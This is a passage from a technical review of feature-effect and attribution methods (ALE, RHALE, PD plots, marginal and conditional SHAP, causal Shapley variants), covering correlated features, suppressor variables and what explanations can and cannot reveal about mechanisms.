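RHALE instead shows the spread of the local effects around the ALE curve. Gkolemis and colleagues use a nearly identical simulation in which the slope of x₂ is either −5 or +5. The ALE curve is flat, but the standard deviation of the local effects is 5, and a plot of their distribution has two peaks, one at each slope. A reader can see that x₂ matters and that its effect depends on something else, but can't tell what that is.

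In wide intervals, the measured spread of local effects can overstate the true spread. In an additive model, the local effect at a given feature value is the same for every data point, so the true spread is zero. But if the model is x₁², its derivative 2x₁ rises from 0 to 2 across an interval from 0 to 1. With evenly spread data, the standard deviation in that interval would be about 0.58, even though the model has no interactions. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that the estimated variance is the true variance plus an error caused by the slope changing within the interval, which is why RHALE searches for intervals where the slope is nearly constant.

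Derivatives can also miss an effect entirely. In the simulation of Gkolemis and colleagues, the output jumps by 10x₂ when x₃ crosses zero but does not otherwise depend on x₃. The derivative with respect to x₃ is therefore zero at every data point, so RHALE gives a flat curve with no spread, and they conclude that x₃ is unrelated to the output. Yet when x₂ is 0.8, moving x₃ from −0.1 to 0.1 raises the output by 8. Standard ALE would at least show large changes of both signs in the interval containing zero, and their spread would expose the effect. A network that has learned a sharp threshold, such as the onset of melting at 0°C, could cause the same problem.

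### Plots for pairs of features

A second-order ALE plot shows how two features interact. The analyst divides the plane of the two features into rectangular cells, and moves each data point to the four corners of its cell, leaving all other features unchanged. The quantity to average is

[f(right, top) − f(left, top)] − [f(right, bottom) − f(left, bottom)]

which measures how much the effect of the first feature changes when the second one increases. For a cell with corners at 0 and 1 on both axes, x₁ + x₂ gives (2 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 0, and x₁x₂ gives (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. The analyst accumulates the averages across the grid in both directions, then subtracts the single-feature ALE effects of the result and centres it. Only the interaction remains.

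In the bike data, the second-order plot for hour and weather ranged from about −50 to +60 rentals, almost as wide a range as the main effect of weather. Bad weather reduced predicted rentals most at rush hour. When the main effects of hour and weather were added to the second-order effect, worse weather lowered the predictions at every hour, but by less than average around midnight. The second-order plot alone therefore rose around midnight as the weather got worse, which could be misread as a sign that people like cycling in the rain at night.

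Second-order plots need far more data. A grid of 100 by 100 intervals has 10,000 cells, so even 17,393 rows would average fewer than two per cell, and correlation between the features would leave many cells empty. ALE still needs only four predictions per data point, while a PD plot for a pair of features needs one prediction per data point for every position on the grid. On Apley and Zhu's laptop, the PD plot took about eight minutes, compared with less than a second for ALE.

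### Grömping's critique

Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, argues that ALE fails when the interacting features are also correlated. The main example is the model

f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂

in which x₁ averages 10, so the average slope of x₂ is −0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 0.5. The PD curve is a straight line with this slope at any correlation. The ALE curve is the same line if the features are independent, but a correlation of −0.9 bends it, with a slope of 0.86 at x₂ = 40 and only 0.14 at x₂ = 60. Rows with a low x₂ tend to have a high x₁, which makes the effect of x₂ steeper.

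Grömping objects that the curve for a single feature includes part of the interaction, which is then missing from the second-order plot. In Grömping's view, ALE treats local changes in the same faulty way that M plots treat predictions, and ALE plots are "defective".

Apley and Zhu had defended this behaviour in a 2019 revision of their paper. They argue that when features are dependent and interact strongly, it is unclear whether any single-feature curve is meaningful, so a reader has to look at the second-order plot anyway. They call the debate "largely academic". Grömping replies that one could excuse M plots with the same reasoning.

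The comparison with M plots is only partly fair. An M plot can show an effect for a feature that the model ignores, but ALE cannot, because moving that feature changes no predictions. The bent curve is also an accurate average of what the model does with the rows that exist at each value of x₂, whereas PD averages over all pairings of x₁ and x₂, including those that never occur. Grömping's shortcut for computing PD curves is to shuffle the values of x₂ among the rows, which destroys the correlation, and then compute the ALE curve, which approximates the PD curve. But Grömping is right that a reader cannot tell from a bend in an ALE curve whether the model responds nonlinearly to that feature or the feature interacts with a correlated one.

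Later guidance only partly reflects this critique. Molnar and colleagues cite it and accept that ALE can give unintuitive curves for simple models with interactions, but they still suggest ALE for dependent features. They recommend interpreting such features jointly, for example with a two-feature ALE plot. Grömping's example shows that interactions can affect ALE values when the interacting features are correlated, although according to *Package ‘ale’* (2025), the manual of an R package, interactions have no effect on them at all.

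PD's advantage in the example also requires a model that is correct everywhere. Grömping trained two random forests on 2,000 points from the same model, again with a correlation of −0.9. Both explained 95.3% of the variance, but across a full grid of feature combinations their mean squared errors were 336 and 133, compared with 0.04 for a linear model of the correct form. The worse forest's PD curve was almost flat, while its ALE curve rose at roughly the right rate in the middle of the range, where most of the data were, and dipped slightly at the ends. Grömping accepts that PD has a severe extrapolation problem with models of this kind, but still doubts that ALE always estimates something reasonable.

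Grömping's alternative, the *stratified PD plot*, divides the data into groups by a correlated feature and draws a PD curve for each group, covering only the values of the plotted feature that occur in that group. Grömping applied this to a random forest that predicts the fuel economy of 392 cars, whose engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. As displacement increased, predicted fuel economy fell steeply among the least powerful fifth of the cars but hardly changed among the most powerful fifth. For a network that predicts evaporation, splitting the data by relative humidity could show whether the predicted effect of wind is stronger in dry air, as FAO's account of the physics suggests it should be.

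## What theory says about SHAP when features are correlated

Correlated features cause a more basic problem for SHAP than for ALE. A trained network cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP values are undefined until a researcher chooses how to fill in a missing feature. The two standard choices give the same SHAP values when features are independent but can give very different values when they are not.

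### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Suppose a network predicts evaporation from temperature and relative humidity, and SHAP needs the value of the coalition that contains only temperature, on an afternoon at 24.5°C. *Marginal SHAP* fills in humidity values from the whole background sample, including the 88% from dawn. *Conditional SHAP* uses only humidity values that occur at about 24.5°C. If x_S stands for the known features and X_R for the rest, the two value functions are

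marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

When only one feature is known, the marginal formula gives the height of a PD plot and the conditional formula gives the height of an M plot. Marginal SHAP extrapolates, as PD plots do, and conditional SHAP mixes in the effects of correlated features, as M plots do.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional formula, but their KernelSHAP computes the marginal one because they assumed independent features to simplify the calculation.

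A linear model shows how far apart the two can be. Let f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where each feature has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and their correlation is r. An observer who knows only x₁ expects x₂ to be rx₁, and one who knows only x₂ expects x₁ to be rx₂. The value functions are then:

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
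| x₁ | b₁x₁ | b₁x₁ + b₂rx₁ |
| x₂ | b₂x₂ | b₂x₂ + b₁rx₂ |
| Both | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ |

In marginal SHAP, x₁ adds b₁x₁ whether it joins first or second, so that is its value. In conditional SHAP, the average over the two joining orders is

φ₁ = ½(b₁x₁ + b₂rx₁) + ½(b₁x₁ − b₁rx₂) = b₁x₁ + (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the same formula and points out that the second term is hard to interpret.

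Now let b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, so the model is f = x₁, and let r = 0.9. At x = (1, 1), marginal SHAP assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Conditional SHAP assigns 0.55 to x₁ and 0.45 to x₂, so almost half the credit goes to a feature the model never uses.

Conditional SHAP can even get the sign of an effect wrong if a reader takes it as a description of the model. At x = (0.4, 1), the prediction is 0.4, which is above the average of 0, but conditional SHAP gives −0.05 to x₁ and 0.45 to x₂. The value for x₁ is negative because SHAP averages the effect of learning x₁ before x₂ and after it. Learning first that x₁ is 0.4 raises the expected prediction by 0.4. If x₂ is already known to be 1, the expected value of x₁ is 0.9, so learning that it is 0.4 lowers the expected prediction by 0.5.

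### Interventions on the inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal SHAP is correct in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers fed into the model. For example, temperature and relative humidity are physically linked in the air, but a researcher can change one in the network's input without changing the other.

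Janzing and colleagues describe this overwriting with the do-operator, Judea Pearl's causal notation for setting a variable by hand instead of observing it. When someone sets the inputs in S by hand, the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution, so the expected output equals the marginal formula.

This argument relies on only one causal fact, that a model's inputs determine its output. Janzing and colleagues stress that they make no claim about causes outside the computer. Marginal SHAP is also commonly called *interventional SHAP*, a name that is easy to misread because the intervention changes a number in the computer's memory, not the physical system.

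Their simplest example has two binary features that are always equal, each being 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and the model f = x₁. At (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives 1/2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while conditional SHAP gives 1/4 to each. Conditional SHAP satisfies the dummy-player axiom even though the model does not use x₂. The axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to the value function, but x₂ adds to the conditional value function because knowing it reveals x₁.

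Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on a human-activity data set with 561 smartphone-sensor features. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and compared the SHAP values with the correct attributions. Marginal SHAP came closer, but they had defined the correct attribution as the feature's coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is the marginal formula for a linear model. The experiment therefore shows that the two versions differ on real data, but not which one to prefer.

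### Predictions where there are no data

The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it evaluates the model at impossible inputs, such as Rozenfeld's example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. Sarpong and Commey attribute this objection to *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019), while Chen and colleagues attribute it to Frye and colleagues. The 2019 paper introduced a conditional version of KernelSHAP.

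The problem is worst when one feature is computed from others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al.) considers a model with features x₁, x₂ and their product x₃. An x₃ taken from another row will almost always differ from the product of x₁ and x₂. The same problem arises in a network that takes temperature, relative humidity and vapour pressure deficit. On the afternoon at 24.5°C and 49% humidity, the deficit is about 1.6 kPa. If marginal SHAP treats the deficit as absent and fills in the value from a dawn row, the network receives a deficit of 0.2 kPa, which is impossible at that temperature and humidity.

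In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) examined what flexible models do at such points. They studied PD plots, *permutation importance* and other methods related to SHAP, but not SHAP itself. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's column and records how much the model's error grows. Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 observations of ten features and a target that was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other.

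Random forests and neural networks with 20 hidden neurons both ranked the two correlated features above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression ranked the features correctly, and the forests and networks did too when the correlation was removed. The error therefore arises only when features are correlated and the model is flexible, a combination that Hooker and Mentch note is very common. In further simulations, larger samples removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

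A smaller simulation shows the cause. The target was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Near the data, the predictions of a random forest trained on 200 points depended almost entirely on x₁. Away from the data, they varied with both features, because they were based on training points from the nearest regions that had any. Shuffling x₂ moved many points into the empty regions, which made x₂ look important.

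Marginal SHAP makes the same kind of substitution, so Kumar and colleagues extend the criticism to it. Suppose a network predicts x₁ wherever x₁ and x₂ are close together, which covers all the data, but predicts (x₁ + x₂)/2 wherever they are far apart. To explain the prediction at (1, 1) with the single background row (−1, −1), SHAP evaluates the network at four points:

- at (−1, −1), the network predicts −1
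- at (1, −1), it predicts 0
- at (−1, 1), it predicts 0
- at (1, 1), it predicts 1

Each feature raises the prediction by 1 whether it is added first or second, so each has a SHAP value of 1. For a model that always outputs x₁, the SHAP values would be 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, even though the two models make identical predictions for every real observation.

The values of 1 and 1 are accurate for the network, which responds to x₂ at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But no training example shaped its behaviour at those points, so the response is an accident of the fit and is not evidence that x₂ affects the target.

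Someone could also exploit this weakness to hide a model's discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on a protected characteristic when given realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates. KernelSHAP's explanations therefore made the models look fair.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) finds extrapolation errors in all non-trivial approaches to variable importance. Its remedies include restricted designs for ALE plots and *knockoffs*, synthetic features that imitate the correlations among the real ones. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing a feature and training a new model, among other options. This avoids extrapolation but, like any ablation experiment, does not explain the original network.

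### Conditional SHAP and the cost of realism

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible inputs by filling in absent features with values that are plausible given the known ones. Aas and colleagues warn that KernelSHAP's assumption that features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. They treat the conditional Shapley values as the true ones and measure error against them. Janzing and colleagues likewise measure error against the definition they favor, so neither set of accuracy tests can show which definition is better.

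Keeping the inputs realistic requires estimating, for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions, the distribution of the absent features given the known ones. Aas and colleagues offer several ways to do this. One assumes that the features are jointly normal, which gives an exact formula for each distribution. Another, a Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's own distribution but assumes a normal pattern of dependence between features. A third doesn't assume normality and gives more weight to training rows whose values are close to the known ones.

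Each of these methods can fail on weather data. In many places rainfall is zero on most days, so it is far from normally distributed, and the dry days are tied, which leaves a copula no natural ranking of them to use. Weighting past days by closeness works when there are few features, but with dozens of known values, hardly any past day is close on all of them.

Frye and colleagues instead train a second network to generate realistic values. Sarpong and Commey call such methods "manifold-aware", meaning that they restrict SHAP to the region of feature combinations that occur in the data. If the second network learns this region badly, its errors enter the attributions, and a reader cannot separate them from the behaviour of the network under study.

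### Choosing by purpose

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The models x₁, x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ then make the same prediction on every real observation. At (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives (1, 0) for the first model, (0, 1) for the second and (5, −4) for the third, but conditional SHAP gives (½, ½) for all three.

An engineer worried about a faulty sensor needs the marginal values, because an error of 0.1 in x₁ would shift the predictions by 0.1, 0 and 0.5 respectively. A scientist who wants to know what the observations contain could reasonably prefer the conditional values, because the observations provide no basis for favouring one feature over the other.

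In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues tested when to use marginal and when to use conditional SHAP values. To see which better explains a model, they used a logistic regression that predicts default from the records of the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of SHAP value, then set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking sometimes gave high ranks to features that the model barely used.

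One experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, equal to the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The model fitted to this response was a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP.

This is probably because a Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If x₁ is the true cause but the model keeps only x₂, and the two have a correlation of 0.9, marginal SHAP gives them values of 0 and 1 at the point (1, 1). Conditional SHAP gives 0.45 and 0.55, which keeps the true cause among the candidates and helps a biologist decide which genes to test. It cannot identify the gene responsible, however, because x₁ would also get 0.45 if x₂ were the cause.

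Chen and colleagues found that changing the model worked about as well as using conditional SHAP. They replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and used marginal SHAP. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating conditional SHAP took six hours. They leave open whether either approach carries over to neural networks.

Chen and colleagues' advice seems to conflict with that of Sarpong and Commey, who recommend marginal SHAP for "mechanism discovery". They disagree partly about what a mechanism is. Sarpong and Commey's recommendation requires that someone could change each feature independently of the others. If that holds and the model is accurate at the new combinations, marginal SHAP describes how such changes would affect the prediction. Chen and colleagues are considering observational data that many different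 models fit equally well, so they give little weight to the features that one model happens to use. Temperature, relative humidity and vapour pressure deficit do not meet Sarpong and Commey's condition, because nobody can change one of them while holding the other two fixed.

Being true to the data also has limits. *Suppressor variables* have no association with the target but help a model by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose the target is a signal, x₁ is a sensor reading equal to the signal plus drift, and x₂ records the drift alone. The model x₁ − x₂ then recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 3 and the drift is 1, marginal SHAP gives 4 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. Conditional SHAP gives them 2.5 and 0.5 if signal and drift are independent, average zero and have the same distribution. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists both versions among the methods that credit suppressor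 variables. This credit reasonably explains the prediction, but it is not evidence that drift and signal are associated.

### Redundant features and groups

Kumar and colleagues conclude that marginal and conditional SHAP are both flawed measures of feature importance. They call the choice between them a "catch-22" because marginal SHAP depends on the model's predictions for inputs far from the data, while conditional SHAP depends on which features the researcher chooses to include.

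The model f = x_A × x_B illustrates the second problem at the point (1, 1), when the features are independent and average zero. Knowing either feature alone leaves the expected prediction at 0, and knowing both raises it to 1, so each gets 1/2. Suppose we add a feature C that is an exact copy of B. In conditional SHAP, knowing A and either B or C is now enough to raise the expected prediction to 1. This is equivalent to Shapley's glove market game, where A corresponds to the player with the only left glove. A gets 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. The model's predictions have not changed, but A now appears four times as important as B instead of equally important.

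A climate data set can easily contain nearly identical features, such as temperatures at neighbouring grid cells or at two nearby heights. The credit humidity gets could then depend on how many temperature columns the researcher included. Marginal SHAP gives no credit to a copy that the network does not use, but chance during training may determine which copies the network uses.

Kumar and colleagues also object to the additivity axiom, for a reason that applies even when features are independent. If a model multiplies several independent features, each with mean zero, every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. For example, if two features have values 4 and 0.5, their product is 2 and each gets 1.

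Grouping removes some of these difficulties. Aas and colleagues propose summing the values of dependent features into one number for the group. A researcher can also treat each group as a single player. Marginal and conditional SHAP then give identical values if the groups are independent of one another, because all the correlation lies inside the groups and SHAP never combines part of one day's weather with part of another's.

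*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail for some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, whereas attributions to groups can succeed. But a group containing temperature, humidity and vapour pressure deficit gets only one number, so it is impossible to tell from that number whether the network responds to heat or to dryness.

### Variants that use causal knowledge

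Another response is to add information to SHAP about which features cause which. Frye and colleagues proposed *asymmetric Shapley values*, which use only the orders in which causes join before their effects. This drops the symmetry axiom, so two features with the same information can get different credit.

Let f = x₁ again, with r = 0.9 and x = (1, 1). If x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ joins first and gets 1, and x₂ gets 0. If x₂ causes x₁, then x₂ joins first and gets 0.9, because the expected prediction given x₂ = 1 is 0.9, and x₁ gets the remaining 0.1. The model and the data are the same in both cases, and only the assumed direction of causation differs.

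Conditional SHAP gives (0.55, 0.45), the average of (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9). Rozenfeld shows that this holds for two features in general and concludes that conditional SHAP is "fundamentally flawed", because it treats a correlation as causation in both directions. Rozenfeld regards the extrapolation problem of marginal SHAP as only a practical one, since more data or a better model could reduce it.

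That conclusion is too strong if a researcher makes no causal claim. Conditional SHAP correctly describes how an observer's expectation of the prediction changes as features become known, and this requires only the correlations. Rozenfeld's objection applies when someone reads 0.45 as the effect of x₂. Better data won't always solve the problem of extrapolation, because no amount of data will include a vapour pressure deficit that contradicts the temperature and humidity.

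Another variant, causal Shapley values from Heskes and colleagues, fills in the absent features according to what would happen if someone set the known ones in the real world. Setting rainfall would then change soil moisture, but not the reverse. Shapley Flow, from Wang and colleagues, assigns credit to the arrows of a causal diagram instead of to its features, so it can show how much of rainfall's influence on a prediction runs through soil moisture. The more recent *cc-Shapley* (2026) also relies on causal context.

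All of them need causal information that the model and the data do not supply. Asymmetric values can work with a partial causal ordering of the features, but Kumar and colleagues consider their sensitivity to that prior knowledge a significant limitation. Rozenfeld replies that omitting causal assumptions only replaces explicit assumptions with hidden ones. In climate data, the assumptions can be hard to state. Dry soil and warm air reinforce each other, so a researcher who has only daily averages of both cannot place one before the other in the causal ordering.

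Even with a correct diagram of the features, these methods do not measure causal effects on the target, because they still divide up the network's prediction.

### What an attribution cannot reveal about changing an input

SHAP values can mislead about the effect of changing an input even when a model has only one feature, and so no correlated features. Kumar and colleagues give the example f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. The average prediction is 0, so at x = 1, where f = 2, the SHAP value is +2. Moving x in either direction from 1 lowers the prediction, because f peaks there, but a reader might take the positive SHAP value to mean that raising x would raise the prediction further.

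*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline. It is linear if its attributions for a weighted sum of models equal the same weighted sum of the models' separate attributions.

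The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, in which a function's behaviour near the data point can vary separately from its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these conditions, a user who sees only a feature's attribution at one point has no method guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the prediction responds to small changes in that feature. The proof covers marginal SHAP, and Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional version to future work.

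Two functions of one feature show why. Let x be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and compare

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 1 + 3x when x is below 0, and 1 − x otherwise

The functions f and g both average 0 and both equal 0.5 at x = 0.5, so each has a SHAP value of 0.5 there. But raising x to 0.6 raises f to 0.6 and lowers g to 0.4. Suppose a user who sees the value 0.5 guesses "rising" with probability p. The guess is right with probability p for f and 1 − p for g, so its average accuracy across the two functions is one half, the same as a coin toss. A very small network can represent either function exactly.

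The difficulty arises because a SHAP value compares the prediction at x with a baseline averaged over the whole background sample. Changing the function far from x can therefore offset the effect of any change near x on the SHAP value.

The theorem covers the worst case and does not show that SHAP performs at chance on every trained network. A user who knows that the model is linear can work out the slope from the SHAP value and the feature's distance from its mean. Using many data points also helps. For example, a dependence plot would reveal the difference between f and g, because with one feature it traces the function itself. Interactions make such plots less reliable.

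Bilodeau and colleagues prove that satisfying completeness and linearity, as SHAP does, does not make an attribution informative about local changes. Some later summaries misstate the theorem. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the question precisely and answer it by running the model repeatedly. To find out whether a network predicts more evaporation when the afternoon is one degree warmer, a researcher can add one degree to the temperature and run the network again. The researcher still has to decide whether to keep relative humidity at 49% or lower it to about 46%, which keeps the amount of water vapour fixed.

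## Why a faithful explanation may not describe a mechanism

Rerunning a network with one input changed shows exactly how that change affects the network's output. Even with the results of every such test, a researcher could support a claim about physics only if the network estimated the relationship in the data well and that relationship resulted from the physical process in question.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, separate the quality of a model from the quality of its explanation. If bad data or careless tuning produces a poor network, any importance score computed from it will mislead, but they attribute this to the network rather than the explanation method. In their view, a method need only describe the given model accurately.

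### From the model to the data

Freiesleben and colleagues divide the error in the first step into two parts. *Model error* is the difference between the trained network's explanation and the one that the best possible predictor would give. *Estimation error* comes from computing the explanation with limited data. They estimated both for their school-grades network by plotting the expected mathematics grade against the Portuguese grade, on a scale of 0 to 20. The curve was precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Few students had grades outside that range, and there the true curve could be far from the plotted one. Most of the uncertainty was model error, so running the same network on more students would hardly have reduced it.

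A single SHAP or ALE plot cannot show how large the model error is, because it describes only one network. To estimate that error, Freiesleben and colleagues retrained the network on resampled data. They also had to assume that the learning algorithm finds the best predictor on average, which nobody can test. For example, if an algorithm always smooths away a sharp threshold, the retrained networks will give similar results even though they are all wrong.

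Freiesleben and colleagues also ask how much a correct explanation confirms a model. Each known property that a network reproduces rules out some of the functions it could have learned, and enough properties would determine the function completely. A humidity curve of the right shape is only one such property, and very different functions can share it.

### From the data to the process

Even the best possible predictor can give a false picture of a mechanism. Zhu and Apley use an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a model predicts scurvy in sailors from how much citrus they eat. Vitamin C prevents scurvy, but the model has no data on vitamin C and would only associate more citrus with less scurvy. A reader might wrongly conclude that citrus itself prevents the disease. Boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors, because boiling breaks down vitamin C.

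The explanation of this model could be perfectly accurate, and even useful, since fresh citrus does prevent scurvy. But it doesn't describe the mechanism, and nobody would notice until someone broke the usual link between citrus and vitamin C. Zhu and Apley suggest that measuring vitamin C and adding it to the model would probably give a better understanding. However, a model with both features could predict scurvy from vitamin C alone, and a reader might then take its flat curve for citrus to mean that citrus is useless.

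An omitted variable can also distort the size of an effect if it is a *confounder*, which affects both the feature and the target. Suppose that passing weather systems bring both moist air and cloud, and that evaporation, in suitable units, equals twice the sunlight minus the humidity. Sunlight and humidity are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is −0.5. Raising the humidity by one unit then lowers evaporation by 1. But a network trained on humidity alone would learn a slope of −2, because each extra unit of humidity comes with half a unit less sunlight on average. PD, ALE and SHAP would all reproduce this slope exactly, giving an effect with the correct sign but twice the true size.

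A *proxy* predicts the target without affecting it. *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”* (Zhao, 2024) tells an invented story about a boy who notices that the BBC's rain forecast has been right five days in a row. He asks whether the weatherman is the Monkey King, who can have rain sent in the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*. A network trained to predict rain would also rely on the forecast, and an accurate explanation would attribute most of the network's prediction to it, even though the forecast does not cause rain.

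The target can also cause the feature. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives an example in which the hours a student spends studying determine the student's grade. A teacher can estimate the hours from the grade, but adding points to the grade will not change how long the student studied.

Buijsman (2023), in *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning*, discusses a model that Caruana and colleagues built to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model gave patients with asthma a lower risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Buijsman calls the level of care a confounder, but it is more exactly a *mediator*, a step on the path from cause to effect, because having asthma led to the extra care. The low risk may therefore be accurate as long as hospitals keep this policy. If hospitals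 instead used the model to decide who could go home, patients with asthma could die.

### A feature with no link to the target

Citrus, humidity, grades and asthma are at least associated with the target in their examples. An explanation can also credit a suppressor variable, such as the drift reading in the sensor example, without any such association. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how common explanation methods treat these variables.

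Their simplest case has the same form as the sensor example, with x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n and the model f = x₁ − x₂, where s is the target and n is independent noise. If s = 1 and n = 2, then x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and the prediction is 1. Assuming that s and n are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and equal variances, the methods give:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP value | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional SHAP value | 1.25 | −0.25 |
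| Slope of the ALE or PD curve | 1 | −1 |
| Slope of the M plot | 0.5 | 0 |

The marginal SHAP values and the ALE slopes describe the model correctly, because raising the recorded x₂ by 1 lowers the prediction by 1. But x₂ neither causes s nor results from it.

Now suppose that x₁ is the flow of water into a tank, x₂ is the flow out, and the target is the change in the amount stored. The two flows are independent, and each is measured relative to its average. The best model is again x₁ − x₂, and the marginal SHAP values at (3, 2) and the ALE slopes are the same as before, 3 and −2 for the SHAP values. Here, however, a larger outflow really does lower the target. Because the two models are identical, a method that only describes how the model responds to its inputs gives the same explanation whether subtracting x₂ removes noise or reflects a physical effect.

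*Explainable AI needs formalization*, by Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, argues that faithful explanations of models in general may not describe a mechanism. The same model weights can cancel noise in one data set and combine independent pieces of information in another. In the paper's medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so the best model may correct for age, which makes age look important.

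Wilming and colleagues also analyse a more general case, in which the noise in x₁ has standard deviation σ₁, x₂ is pure noise with standard deviation σ₂, and the correlation between the two noises is c. For every unit of weight on x₁, the best linear model puts −cσ₁/σ₂ on x₂. PD curves and marginal SHAP values contain this weight unchanged, so they credit x₂ unless c is zero. The weight on x₂ can be more than twice the weight on x₁, so Wilming and colleagues warn that keeping only the top-ranked features does not solve the problem. SHAP is less vulnerable to this than the raw weights, because it multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its mean. In the two-feature case, SHAP values vary less for x₂ than for x₁. With more features, however, a suppressor could outrank a feature that is weakly related to the target. In an earlier benchmark with 64 features, *Scrutinizing XAI using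 linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), most methods highlighted the suppressors.

Researchers often check an explanation by removing a supposedly important feature and seeing whether accuracy drops. In the example of s and n, this check would support the credit given to x₂. Deleting x₂ from the formula raises the mean squared error from zero to the variance of n, and shuffling x₂ raises it to twice that. The check correctly shows that x₂ helps prediction, but it doesn't show why x₂ helps.

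Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum standard, the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if it gives credit only to features that are statistically associated with the target. M plots and a method called Pattern both meet the standard in this example. For a linear model, Pattern calculates the covariance between each feature and the model's output, and this covariance is zero for x₂.

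The standard may be too strict for physics. A method that meets it could not credit either of two coins that determine a target only in combination. *cc-Shapley* raises the same concern that interactions can create information that no single variable contains. Wilming and colleagues leave interactions to future work. The standard is also too weak to establish a mechanism, because the humidity feature with the doubled slope would meet it. Haufe and colleagues call the standard necessary but not sufficient.

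According to *Feature salience*, confounding can reduce a model's performance on new data if the relationship is unstable, whereas suppression often helps. A SHAP value alone does not show whether a feature is a confounder or a suppressor.

### What an "intervention" on an input changes

The intervention in interventional (marginal) SHAP changes only the model's input. In the example of s and n, overwriting x₂ with a value one unit higher lowers the prediction by 1. If the physical noise rises by one unit, however, x₁ and x₂ both rise, and neither the prediction nor the signal changes. The SHAP value of −2 therefore does not even describe how the prediction would respond to a change in the physical noise.

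Zhao distinguishes "explaining a machine" from "explaining the real world". No hidden variable can confound the relationship between a network's inputs and its output, but the real-world quantity it predicts can depend on variables nobody measured.

A feature's effect on the prediction also depends on which other features change with it. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that PD plots show *natural direct effects*, the effects of changing one feature while the others keep their existing values. The *total effect* also includes the effects of any changes that the feature causes in the others, and calculating it requires a causal model of the features. For example, if a network has both temperature and vapour pressure deficit as inputs but uses only the deficit, its PD curve for temperature is flat, even though warming the air would change the deficit and therefore the predicted evaporation.

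Zhao gives an example in which even unlimited data would not be enough to determine the total effect. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin flips with values of +1 or −1, and let the model output x₂. The PD and ALE curves for x₁ are flat. But suppose the world produces x₂ by multiplying x₁ by a third, hidden coin flip. The two features are still independent, so the data look the same, but flipping x₁ in the world would flip x₂ and reverse every prediction.

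### When an effect curve shows a causal effect

PD curves can show causal effects under some conditions. Zhao and Hastie point out that the formula for a PD curve is the same as Pearl's *back-door adjustment*, which calculates causal effects from observations:

E[ Y | do(X₁ = x₁) ] = ∫ E[ Y | X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂ ] p(x₂) dx₂

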